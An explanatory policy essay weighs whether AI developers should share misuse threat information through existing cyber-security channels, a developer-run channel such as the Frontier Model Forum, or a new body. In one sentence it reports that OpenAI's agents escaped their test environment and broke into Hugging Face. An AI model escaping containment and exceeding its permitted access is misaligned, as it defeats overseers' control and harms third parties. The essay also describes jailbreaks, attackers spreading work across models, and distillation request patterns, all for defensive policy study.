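# Whether misuse of frontier AI models needs its own threat-sharing channels

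## How cyber-security shares threat information, and what AI developers can add

In threat-information sharing, organisations tell each other who is carrying out cyber attacks, how the attackers break in and which weaknesses they use. Attackers reuse tools and methods across victims, so a company that has just caught an attack often has the information that would stop the next one. Since the late 1990s, companies, industry bodies and governments have set up threat-sharing channels, which are standing arrangements for passing on this information.

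AI developers now hold some threat information too. They train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and most of them also serve those models to users over the internet. Some of those users are criminals or work for a state. When they misuse a model, meaning they use it to do harm against the developer's rules, the developer can sometimes see it happening. Security specialists, AI developers and officials disagree about whether developers should share what they see through existing cyber-security channels, a channel that AI developers run among themselves, or a new body led by government.

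### Who shares what

Much of what the public knows about attackers comes from security vendors, the companies that sell protective software or investigate break-ins. A vendor sees attacks on many customers and publishes threat reports, which describe in prose an attacker, its targets and its methods. Paying customers usually get more information, through data feeds that their security tools can read.

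Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are membership bodies that pool threat information for one sector. They go back to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), in which President Clinton told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure to create such a center. Critical infrastructure meant systems essential to the economy and government, such as telecommunications, energy and banking. The center would gather information from companies, remove the sensitive parts and pass the rest to industry and to a warning center at the FBI. It could also pass government warnings to industry. Clinton left the design to the private sector but suggested the Centers for Disease Control as a model, meaning a technical body that keeps statistics and has no power to regulate or prosecute.

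Clinton's directive described a single center, but industry built one for each sector. Financial companies launched theirs in 1999, according to a history by NDISAC, the equivalent body for defence firms. Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) reports that by January 2001 nineteen technology companies had formed another, after those for banking, telecommunications and electric power. Companies worried about the law from the start. The directive commissioned studies of liability and of legal obstacles to sharing, and in 2001 members of Congress were already working on bills to make companies more comfortable with it. The main US law on such sharing dates from 2015.

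Governments also run national response teams, which collect reports from many sources and warn likely victims. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook for the US standards agency NIST, gives an example. The US team learns that a foreign group is using servers inside the country to attack American companies, most of them in aviation, and sends the targets the web addresses and malware involved. The companies find further traces and report them back, and the team removes the companies' names before passing the new traces to other firms. Some government feeds are mostly automated, such as the Department of Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which sends data from machine to machine. By early July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency in charge of this work, had also set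 up ANCHOR-CI, a framework for exchanging information with infrastructure companies, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026).

Analysts share a good deal of information outside any institution, swapping findings on mailing lists and in chat rooms, often with people they know only by reputation. Johnson and colleagues note that these groups follow basic rules of conduct, that their membership shifts and is sometimes anonymous, and that nobody vouches for the quality of what members post. A formal community such as an ISAC can vet its members, charge fees and require confidentiality agreements. An organisation may well need several of these channels, since each tends to specialise in one type of information.

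### One warning, from detection to block

Suppose a bank's staff receive an email with an infected attachment, similar to a scenario in the NIST handbook, and one employee opens it. The malware installs itself and contacts a server the attacker controls to get instructions. The bank's security team notices the unusual traffic, disconnects the computer and analyzes the file.

The team now has indicators, which are technical traces that others can search for: the sender's address, the internet address of the attacker's server, and the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents that identifies it like a fingerprint. It also knows some of the attacker's techniques, the methods used to carry out each step. Security teams label these using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each technique a number. T1547.001, for example, covers adding malware to the programs that Windows starts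 when a user logs on. A machine can search for an indicator in moments, but an attacker can change one almost as fast, for example by renting a new server. Attackers take longer to change their techniques, but detecting techniques takes more skill.

The team cleans the data before sending it out. Johnson and colleagues advise companies to focus on the attacker's addresses and mask their own, because network records can reveal how a company has built its defences and even who its users are. The team also removes personal details from the email sample. Each masked address must have the same stand-in throughout, or analysts can't follow the attack through the data.

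The team then marks how widely the warning may be shared, usually with the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of response teams, maintains the protocol and last revised it in 2022.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
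| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but no public channel |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If the bank sends the ISAC a warning marked AMBER, the ISAC's managers may distribute it to the members, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022). An ordinary member may not distribute it to the group. Under AMBER+STRICT, even the managers must first ask the bank. The labels are not legally binding. Members follow them because they want to keep receiving warnings, and because some have signed agreements with the same rules.

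To let other companies' machines read the warning, the team writes it in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard language for describing attacks. A STIX file is in effect a diagram of objects joined by labelled links. *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)*, from the industry standards body OASIS, gives an example involving banks. A campaign links to the attacker behind it, the attacker to a piece of malware, and the malware to the domain it contacts and the technique it uses. An indicator, here a change to the Windows registry, links to the malware it reveals. Companies can send these files between computers using a second standard, TAXII. Both standards began as specifications from the Department of Homeland Security, and OASIS (2021) approved the present versions in June 2021. TAXII works for companies that deal directly with each other, for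 a single source with many subscribers, and for a hub that takes in information from its members and sends it out again, as an ISAC usually does.

The bank's warning reaches the other members. One of them employs malware specialists, who study the sample, find more of the attacker's servers and send those addresses back through the ISAC. An insurer's systems import the whole set. Its firewall blocks connections to the servers, and its analysts search old logs for signs of an earlier break-in. The next infected email to reach the insurer may still fool somebody, but the malware cannot connect to those servers. Security people describe the aim as letting "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security.

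The chain works this well only if the insurer has the staff and tools to use what it receives. The sender must also be able to correct or withdraw an indicator, because an incorrect one can make hundreds of companies block a harmless website.

### What an AI developer can see, and what it cannot

The bank first learns of the attack when the email arrives. By then the attacker has chosen the bank, collected employees' names, drafted a message that a payroll clerk would believe, and written and debugged the malware. An attacker who used a model on a developer's servers for any of this may have left a record there of the requests and the model's answers. The record would also include account signals, which are details of a user's identity or behaviour that point to misuse, such as a payment card, a phone number, the hours of activity, or a run of similar questions from several accounts.

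Unlike a server address, requests to an AI model can reveal what someone intends, sometimes before there is a victim. They also include plans that the attacker later dropped, which leave no trace on anyone's network. The developer can respond at once by closing the account, although the user may open another with a competitor.

Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists four threat reports that OpenAI published between 2024 and June 2025. The earliest covers a covert Iranian influence operation, and the next covers "influence and cyber operations." So a developer's investigators find propaganda as well as hacking, and a propaganda campaign may not involve a break-in or a network to defend.

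The developer usually loses sight of an attack at about the point where the bank first sees it. Once the model has returned a draft email, the developer does not normally learn whether anyone sent it, who opened it or what the malware did next. Often it cannot tell whether a user is an attacker, because a tester hired to probe the bank's defences asks for much the same things as a thief, and the text of a request may not show which of them wrote it. If the user comes through another company's app, the developer may see only that company's account.

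Openly released models are a bigger gap. Anyone with suitable hardware can run their own copy, and no developer sees the requests. A careful attacker can also divide the work so that each company sees only a fragment that looks innocent. The attacker can get the email from one company's model and part of the code from another's, then do the incriminating remainder on a private copy of an open model.

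Developers can see somewhat more of an attack when the attacker uses an agent, a model that takes actions with tools over many steps. If a hosted agent runs commands inside a victim's network, the results pass back through the developer's servers so that the model can choose its next step. The developer then sees part of the intrusion, perhaps before the victim does, but only the part that involves the agent.

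### Four kinds of information

"AI threat information" covers at least four things, which are useful to different people.

The first is misuse by users, such as when an account asks for help with fraud, malware or a weapon. Other developers can use information about the account, since the same person may also use their services. The intended victims can use whatever the conversation reveals about targets and tools. Nearly all of this information may be personal data, and the suspicion of misuse may be wrong.

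Then there are weaknesses in a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse, and one that works on one developer's model may work on another's. Here the people who can act are mostly other developers. A hospital's security team can do little with a jailbreak, whereas an attacker can use it immediately, so wide distribution has a cost that it does not have for a malicious server's address. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions plans to share material that is too hazardous to publish. (The Forum is an industry body of AI developers.)

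Attacks on the developer itself are more familiar to cyber-security. If thieves break in to steal a model, the developer is a victim much like a hacked bank, with server addresses and file hashes to share. Illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another developer's outputs without permission, fits less well because the attack may consist entirely of ordinary-looking requests from many accounts. Distillation can copy the original model's abilities without its safeguards.

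The last kind, a newly found dangerous capability, involves no attacker. A developer tests a model before release and discovers that it can do something hazardous. For example, Hersman (2026) reports in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that in spring 2026 Anthropic judged the cyber abilities of its model Mythos 5 hazardous enough to slow the release. There is nothing to block after such a finding, but sharing it gives governments, other developers and the owners of vulnerable systems time to prepare.

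The Frontier Model Forum's agreement names three categories, which do not match these four exactly. *FMF Information Sharing* lists them as threats, capabilities of concern, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. It defines threats as those aimed at gaining unauthorised access to models or manipulating them, which does not cover a fraudster who simply asks a model for a well-written email. The members clearly have misuse in mind, since they may use the information they receive to improve systems that detect it, but misuse has no category of its own.

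A single case can produce several kinds of threat information. Suppose a user jailbreaks a model, gets working malware and attacks a bank with it. Other developers need the jailbreak and the account signals, while banks need the malware's hash and the server's address. Sending all of this to everyone would needlessly spread the jailbreak to many more people, but sending it only to other developers would leave the banks unwarned.

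### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI incidents often conflate. Information sharing aims to prevent harm. It is continuous and mostly voluntary, and information flows in several directions. Incident reporting is one-way communication to an authority about an event that has already happened, usually because a law or order requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

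In the bank's case, the warning through the ISAC is sharing, a legally required notice to the bank's regulator is reporting, and disconnecting the infected computer is response. The same facts may serve all three, but the speed and certainty required differ. The insurer wants a server address within minutes, even if the bank is only fairly sure of it. A regulator can wait longer for an account of causes and losses, but will expect it to be right. Reports also have uses that a warning does not, such as evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurers, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions.

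The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing should stay separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report. It would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. The worry is reasonable, since companies will share half-formed suspicions only if doing so does not oblige them to report. But the position also suits the Forum's members, who would carry the reporting duties, and it is not a reason to make those duties light. A company may have good reason to tell its competitors about a jailbreak in confidence and still owe the public an account of the harm that followed.

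### What "separate" can mean

People who call for a separate channel for AI misuse may be asking for any of four things.

They may want only AI developers, or only those with frontier models, to receive the information. This makes most sense for jailbreaks, because outsiders gain little from the details and a leak does harm. An ISAC can host a closed group, so this does not require a new organisation.

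AI developers may also want a separate contract covering what they may share and what recipients may do with it, because they compete with one another and hold their users' private conversations. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed one in March 2025. An existing body could administer the same contract.

The demand may also be for a separate data format. STIX was designed mainly to describe files, domains and network traffic, so developers might want a standard way to describe a jailbreak or a pattern of requests. Data in such a format could still be sent over the TAXII connections that ISACs already use.

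The most ambitious version is a separate institution with its own staff, money and authority. Hersman wants an AI threat fusion center. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group associated with the chip maker NVIDIA, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The US government said in July that it would formally bring AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

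Other plans build on existing channels. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on how partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its existing programme for working with companies, could voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. A later proposal falls between creating a new channel and using an existing one. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported on a call for the United States to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. Other sectors built their ISACs around that status, so an ISAC for AI could be a new organisation within a system that is nearly thirty years old.

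Arguments for one kind of separation do not automatically support another. The need to keep jailbreaks within a closed circle is no reason to withhold a phishing server's address from banks, and a gap in STIX does not by itself justify a new agency. Each separation also duplicates work and leaves some defenders outside the group that has the warning. We therefore need to ask, for each kind of information, which of the four separations, if any, would get a usable warning to somebody who can act on it when the existing channels would not.

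## The case for using existing cyber-security channels

The simplest proposal is to send warnings about AI misuse through existing cyber-security channels. On this view, an AI developer is one more company that sometimes learns of an attack early, so it should join an ISAC, report to CISA and publish threat reports, as security vendors do. Supporters accept that these channels have faults but think repairing them would take less time and money than building a new one.

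### Same victims, mostly the same methods

Staff at a hospital hit by ransomware need to know which addresses to block, which flaw to patch and what the intruder is likely to do next, whether or not an AI model wrote the code. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents to scout targets, exploit weaknesses, move through networks and copy data out. Attackers did all of this before they had AI models, and MITRE ATT&CK already catalogues the techniques.

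Existing channels also reach many of the likely victims. Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, expects the greatest effect on small operators in water, energy, health care and local government. Skilled attackers often ignored them because they weren't worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort. Many such operators already belong to the Multi-State ISAC, which serves thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A new institution would have to recruit the same organisations or give its warnings to the Multi-State ISAC to distribute.

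A channel organised around frontier models would also be a poor fit for many attacks, because it would start from the model used. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan OpenAI published in April 2026, warns that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models, and that attackers already spread their work over several models, accounts and platforms. If the attacker runs an open model privately, the first evidence comes from a victim. An ISAC can circulate that evidence without knowing which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used a model at all.

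"Mostly known techniques" leaves room for new ones. Meserole mentions malware, first seen in autumn 2025, that calls a general-purpose model during the attack to write malicious functions on demand. If the code changes every time, a file hash from one victim won't help the next one detect it. But existing channels carry more than hashes. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) describes how the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security companies, lets members read one another's research before publication. A research post can explain how an attack works and connect details that looked unrelated. Brown, whose company Trinity Cyber is a member, values that more than the indicators alone.

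### Trust and attention

Members of a sharing group hand over information that could embarrass them or help a competitor, and the Traffic Light labels that restrict its use have no legal force. Members therefore need some experience of the people who receive it. The Frontier Model Forum's history gives a rough idea of how long it takes to gain that experience. By Meserole's account, the Forum dates from mid-2023, and its members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025. So a handful of companies that had already chosen to work together needed more than a year and a half, though they presumably spent only part of it on the agreement. A body that joined AI developers to hundreds of banks, hospitals and utilities could well need longer.

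Each new channel also needs people to read it. Trinity Cyber sends the Cyber Threat Alliance several thousand indicators a week, and Brown points out that recipients still have to judge the evidence and decide whether it matters to their own defences. A large bank can assign an analyst to another feed, but a water utility with a two-person IT department probably can't. If the new feed overlaps with the old one, the utility's staff will check the same attack twice. CISA has also lost staff, and would have to take people for a new body from those who run the present programmes.

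This argument is strong against a new institution that every defender is supposed to join. It is much weaker against a closed group in which AI developers compare jailbreaks, because such a group takes time only from the developers' own investigators.

There is some official support for using existing channels. Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" against AI-enabled attacks, though this appeal is too general to settle what to do about any particular channel. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that on 7 December 2026 the White House told regulators to review their existing policies and find ways to encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily with government and each other.

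### What Meserole asked Congress to do

In his testimony to the cyber-security subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee on 4 June 2026, Meserole argued that the cyber abilities of the newest models should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, for example, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93%. If officials were caught off guard, he said, they should take it as a warning and strengthen the partnerships and sharing channels they already had.

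But officials were surprised even though the channels existed while the trend was building, which might mean that the channels don't work. Meserole would presumably answer that few of them carried information about frontier models until recently. That is plausible, but it makes his case depend on whether the old channels can be adapted to carry it.

He made three recommendations about sharing. The main one was to improve existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels", because building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective.

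The existing channels he names include the voluntary arrangements that many AI developers have with the US government, including those with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. They also include the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. He describes both as complementing the ISACs, ISAC-like organisations that are not tied to one sector, and the councils through which each industry deals with government. He would therefore keep a separate membership and contract for AI developers rather than have them take everything to an ISAC, but he objects to adding a new institution.

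Meserole runs one of the channels he wants to preserve, although he told the subcommittee that the Forum does not lobby and that he would not advocate specific policy measures. The Forum's agreement was fifteen months old when he testified, and it came two months after CISA's playbook on sharing AI incidents. Someone applying his rule strictly at the start of 2025 might have advised the developers against making their own agreement. But a working arrangement is worth keeping even if it is new, and his point about the drawbacks of starting again applies to the Forum's channel as much as to an ISAC.

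Second, he recommended clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. AI developers compete with each other, so their lawyers worry about any standing exchange of information between them, and some technical details about models may be subject to export rules. He wanted the guidance to be especially clear about distillation. He also asked the government to explain how agencies will treat sensitive information that companies hand over voluntarily, and when the public could obtain it. Developers would face the same obstacles in a new body unless Congress wrote exemptions into the law that created it, and Congress could write those exemptions for the existing bodies instead.

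The third was to prefer signal to volume, so that important warnings don't get lost among technical details. Some existing channels, such as automated feeds and indicator exchanges, are poorly suited to this because they depend on volume, while a developer that has found one worrying account has perhaps a page of prose to share. If Meserole is right about what is useful, AI developers belong in the channels where analysts talk to each other, such as an ISAC's working groups or the alliance's exchange of unpublished research.

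### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI writes in its April plan that it wants to "plug into the structures that government already uses" for cyber defence, intelligence sharing and incident response. It then suggests that government lead in setting up a real-time coordination hub, where AI companies, cloud providers and others would share threat information and put urgent protections in place. It also calls for AI developers to share abuse patterns, indicators, and attackers' infrastructure and tactics with each other faster, through the Frontier Model Forum "or similar trusted mechanisms".

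OpenAI thus supports all three kinds of channel. The requests may be compatible, since the hub could be a team inside CISA that uses existing agreements and staff, but it could equally be a new organisation. OpenAI lists the hub under existing government channels, which suggests a team inside CISA. However, the plan doesn't specify who would run the hub or under what legal authority, so people on either side of the dispute can cite the plan.

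The plan better explains why a developer would want to join the existing system. OpenAI asks the government for information about attackers, their tools and their favoured targets, so that it can detect misuse earlier. It also describes checking suspected misuse against trusted intelligence sources to identify attackers or compromised accounts. Suppose an ISAC has circulated the address of a server that a ransomware group controls, and someone logs in to an AI service from that address. A developer that has received the address can look closely at the account, even if its requests seem harmless on their own. A group made up only of AI developers would not help much here, because its members would lack the evidence that banks and security vendors collect.

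In August 2026 a wider group endorsed a similar position. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter, calls on governments to "strengthen existing government and industry channels" for threat intelligence and incident response coordination. The supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*. The letter also calls on AI companies to share "credible threat assessments" with governments, security partners and the maintainers of open-source software. Such assessments are much easier to share than details of a user's account, and the signatories did not promise to use any particular channel, so the letter shows little more than a general preference for existing channels.

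On 21 October OpenAI published a blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which it described as building on the April plan. This suggests that the April requests still stand, but the emphasis had shifted. After OpenAI's own agents escaped their test environment in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI wanted governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. It also called for stronger public institutions, and that support could help either an existing agency such as CISA or a new one do more.

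### Sending a report to CISA

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which dates from 2021, comes closest of the existing programmes to inviting AI developers by name. It developed its January 2025 AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook from two exercises in which officials and companies rehearsed incidents involving AI systems.

Under the playbook's checklist, a company that has suffered an incident or found a vulnerability describes what happened, how it noticed, and which AI systems are affected, and adds any indicators and techniques it has found. It marks the submission with a Traffic Light label. CISA then checks the information and compares it with other sources. Within the limits of the label, it can notify organisations at risk, give partners ways to detect the attack, publish an advisory, or work with other agencies and companies against the attacker's infrastructure.

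Most of this would suit a developer that had caught a hacker using its model. But the playbook's definition of an incident centres on threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems connected with it, or of the information they hold. That clearly covers breaking in to copy a model, but not using a model to commit ordinary fraud, which also falls outside the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a threat. The playbook does encourage partners to share suspicious activity and emerging threats before an incident occurs, and a developer could report misuse that way.

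This problem is encouraging for supporters of existing channels, because CISA could add misuse to the checklist when it revises the document, which is far less work than founding an institution. But the existence of a checklist doesn't show that developers fill it in, and a developer with a doubtful case may not report it if the form has no obvious place for it.

### Which AI developers already take part

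Several of the largest AI developers have belonged to cyber-security bodies for years because they were technology companies first. Their staff therefore know how the labels work and whom to call. Microsoft helped found the IT sector's ISAC in 2001. Microsoft and the cloud divisions of Amazon and Google were among the first partners of the JCDC, and Google Cloud joined a programme for critical suppliers at the financial sector's ISAC in 2022.

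The companies that began as AI laboratories have shorter records. OpenAI took part in the first JCDC exercise on AI in 2024. In its April plan, however, OpenAI names no ISAC or alliance that it belongs to, and its wish to "plug into" government structures suggests that it was not yet fully connected to them. The Cyber Threat Alliance suits such a company less well, since it exists for security firms that can supply indicators steadily.

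Membership in an ISAC is also weak evidence that a company shares information about misuse of its models. Its cloud division may send the ISAC plenty of information about attacks on its servers but nothing about model misuse, which a different team may investigate. Stronger evidence would be a case in which activity on a model user's account led to a warning that reached a bank or hospital through an ISAC in time to help.

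The partnerships described here between AI developers and defenders offer model access, training and support, though such announcements can easily give the impression that developers already share misuse threats through existing cyber-security channels. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, training and support for defenders of essential services, and announced a pilot with the Multi-State ISAC. The pilot gives a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders guided training and hands-on help in using the models to check possible weaknesses, decide which to fix first and coordinate the repairs. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) also describes a programme to train state and local defenders to use OpenAI's models.

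That is help with tools, and OpenAI did not offer in the announcement to send the ISAC what its investigators learn about attackers who use its products. Two programmes that Meserole praises, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, likewise help approved security specialists find and repair vulnerabilities. A developer could spend heavily on such programmes without telling any utility that an attacker had been asking about its pumps.

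The pilot could still make misuse sharing easier later. OpenAI's staff will get to know people at the ISAC and some of its members, so an investigator who finds a plan to attack a water system will have someone to call. If the argument from trust is right, this is how channels usually begin. But misuse sharing would need a further agreement on what OpenAI passes on and what the ISAC may do with it.

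### Companies whose product the attacker uses

Critics of the existing channels object that ISACs serve companies that get attacked, such as a bank reporting an intrusion. An AI developer reporting misuse has to describe what its own customer did with its product, perhaps to another member of the same ISAC. The developer may fear that the victim will blame it, and it has to reveal something about a user who expected privacy. The other members may wonder how much the developer is leaving out.

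Email, hosting and cloud companies have dealt with misuse of their services for decades. Attackers send phishing messages from ordinary mail accounts, rent servers to control their malware and register domains that imitate banks. Since the 1990s, network operators have by convention kept an "abuse" address for complaints about their users. Large mail providers later added feedback loops. When someone marks a message as spam, their provider reports it to the network it came from, which can then find the sender and close the account. These reports use a standard format published in 2010.

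These companies also cooperate in responding to serious intrusions. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malware in a software update from the company SolarWinds, and thousands of organisations installed it. After the discovery that December, the security firm FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy to take over a domain that the malware contacted and use it to make some copies of the malware shut down. GoDaddy could help whether or not it was a victim, because it controlled something the attackers relied on, as an AI developer does when an attacker relies on its model.

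The precedent involves several of the same companies. Of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud services, and Google and Microsoft also run two of the largest email services. Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers of all kinds, publishes reports on how they use AI models, and Meserole relies on these reports in his testimony. Google evidently did not need a separate organisation to begin treating model misuse as part of its ordinary threat work. So the objection applies mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers without that history, and they could adopt the older providers' practices.

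An important weakness in the comparison is that AI misuse is harder to trace to a provider. An email carries a record of the servers it passed through, so the victim can tell which provider to complain to, but nothing in a well-written phishing message shows which model drafted it. AI developers therefore receive few of the complaints that alert mail providers to abuse they have missed, and must find most misuse themselves. Malware that calls a model during an attack is an exception, because it has to contact whoever hosts the model. If the host is a commercial service, the victim's network logs may show the connection, and an analyst may find the account's access key in the code. An ISAC would be a sensible place to collect such traces and send them to the developer.

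AI developers' evidence is also more sensitive than what a hosting company usually needs to share. A host can report that a server is spreading malware without opening its customer's files. A developer often knows that a user is dangerous only because of what the user wrote, so it must either reveal part of the conversation or ask others to trust its judgement. If the conversation contains a server address or the name of a target, the developer can avoid this choice by sharing only that detail.

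While still using the general cyber-security bodies for some things, the email companies set up a working group against messaging abuse in 2004, now called M3AAWG. There they could compare methods for stopping spam with others who faced the same problem. It made sense to discuss filters among themselves and to send warnings about attackers to a much wider audience. AI developers could divide what they share in the same way.

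## The case for a channel run by AI developers

The case for a separate channel among AI developers is that only they can improve their models' safeguards, just as only mail providers can improve the spam filters they compare with each other. A further concern is that the information developers would share is more dangerous than information about spam filters if it spreads.

### Who can act on a jailbreak

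Suppose investigators at one developer find a wording that gets their model to give biological advice it should refuse. They send it to a competitor, whose staff try it on their own models that afternoon. If it works, they can respond in ways that only an AI developer can, by adjusting the filter that screens requests, adding the example to the next round of safety training, and searching their records for users who have already tried it.

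Account signals are also mainly useful to other developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) anticipates that cyber misuse "may be viable from any frontier model", so a ban by one company may achieve little unless that company shares the user's payment card details or phone number with the others.

A leaked jailbreak stays useful to attackers until every developer has fixed its models. Leaked evidence of biological misuse can be worse, because the conversation that proves it may contain the instructions the safeguards were meant to withhold. An ISAC with thousands of members would struggle to keep such material secret. Six companies can sign a contract, name the employees who may see the material, and, if it leaks, have a fair chance of finding out who leaked it.

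A small group may also share more than a sector-wide body, where many members are too small to contribute much. Members of the small group face many of the same attackers and employ people to investigate them, so each has something to share. If one takes information without sharing any, the other five will probably notice. The Frontier Model Forum also argues for a narrow scope, because it brings together the teams that build the defences, and they keep taking part because they get information they need.

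### What the six companies agreed

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. On 28 March 2025, it announced that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed the agreement. Sharing is voluntary and, for now, limited to those six. The information must fall into one of three categories and concern major risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

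| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (crafted to make a model go wrong), data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) |
| Threats | Threats of unauthorised access to frontier models, or of manipulating them | Potential attackers, methods of attack, cyber-threat indicators |
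| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Abilities related to CBRN threats, offensive cyber attacks and model autonomy |

The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security, including improving threat detection, testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents. For instance, a member may turn a jailbreak reported by a competitor into training examples that fix the same weakness in its own model, but may not use the information to make its products more attractive in other ways. Without such limits, a company would have good reason not to tell five competitors about its model's weaknesses.

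The Forum had tried a simpler form of sharing before its members signed the agreement. It helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published threat reports.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", which are requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack. This may be some of the channel's most useful work, because if developers differ widely on which of these requests to allow, a patient attacker can look for the most lenient model.

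The Forum then planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels to governments and others as needed. In May it said it was still working to include more companies, but it named none and set no date.

### Misuse that the agreement may miss

The Forum defines threats as attacks on models, so whether the agreement covers a malicious user depends on how he got the model's help. If he jailbroke the model to get ransomware, members can share the jailbreak as a vulnerability and describe him as someone who manipulated a model. If he used a stolen account, he gained unauthorised access, and the same is probably true if he returned under a false name after the company banned him.

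A customer with an ordinary account could ask a series of questions about industrial control software that the model has no reason to refuse, then use the answers to attack a water utility. He would not have tricked the model or broken into anything belonging to the developer, so his case would fit none of the three categories unless the conversations revealed a dangerous new ability.

Members may read the definition more broadly in practice. Before the agreement, the Forum drew other members' attention to OpenAI's threat reports, which are largely about people who use OpenAI's models against others. But a lawyer who has to approve sending a customer's details to a competitor will want the contract to cover the case. The six companies could add a category for users who seek serious harm to third parties. They would then have to decide how much evidence justifies naming a person, which is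 harder than deciding whether to share a jailbreak.

### Cooperation against illicit distillation

The clearest known use of the channel concerns illicit distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

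Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which resell access to several companies' models through large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes how distillers may ask a model to write out its reasoning step by step, to improve someone else's reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the standards it applied. A teacher might ask for any of these, so a single request reveals very little, and developers have to look for volume and repetition across many accounts. Comparing records helps because the same proxy service may use the same payment methods or internet addresses with several companies. Anthropic identified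 the three developers from its own technical records and, in some cases, with confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their platforms. It did not name the partners or say how they had communicated, so the case supports cooperation between companies in general more than it supports the Forum.

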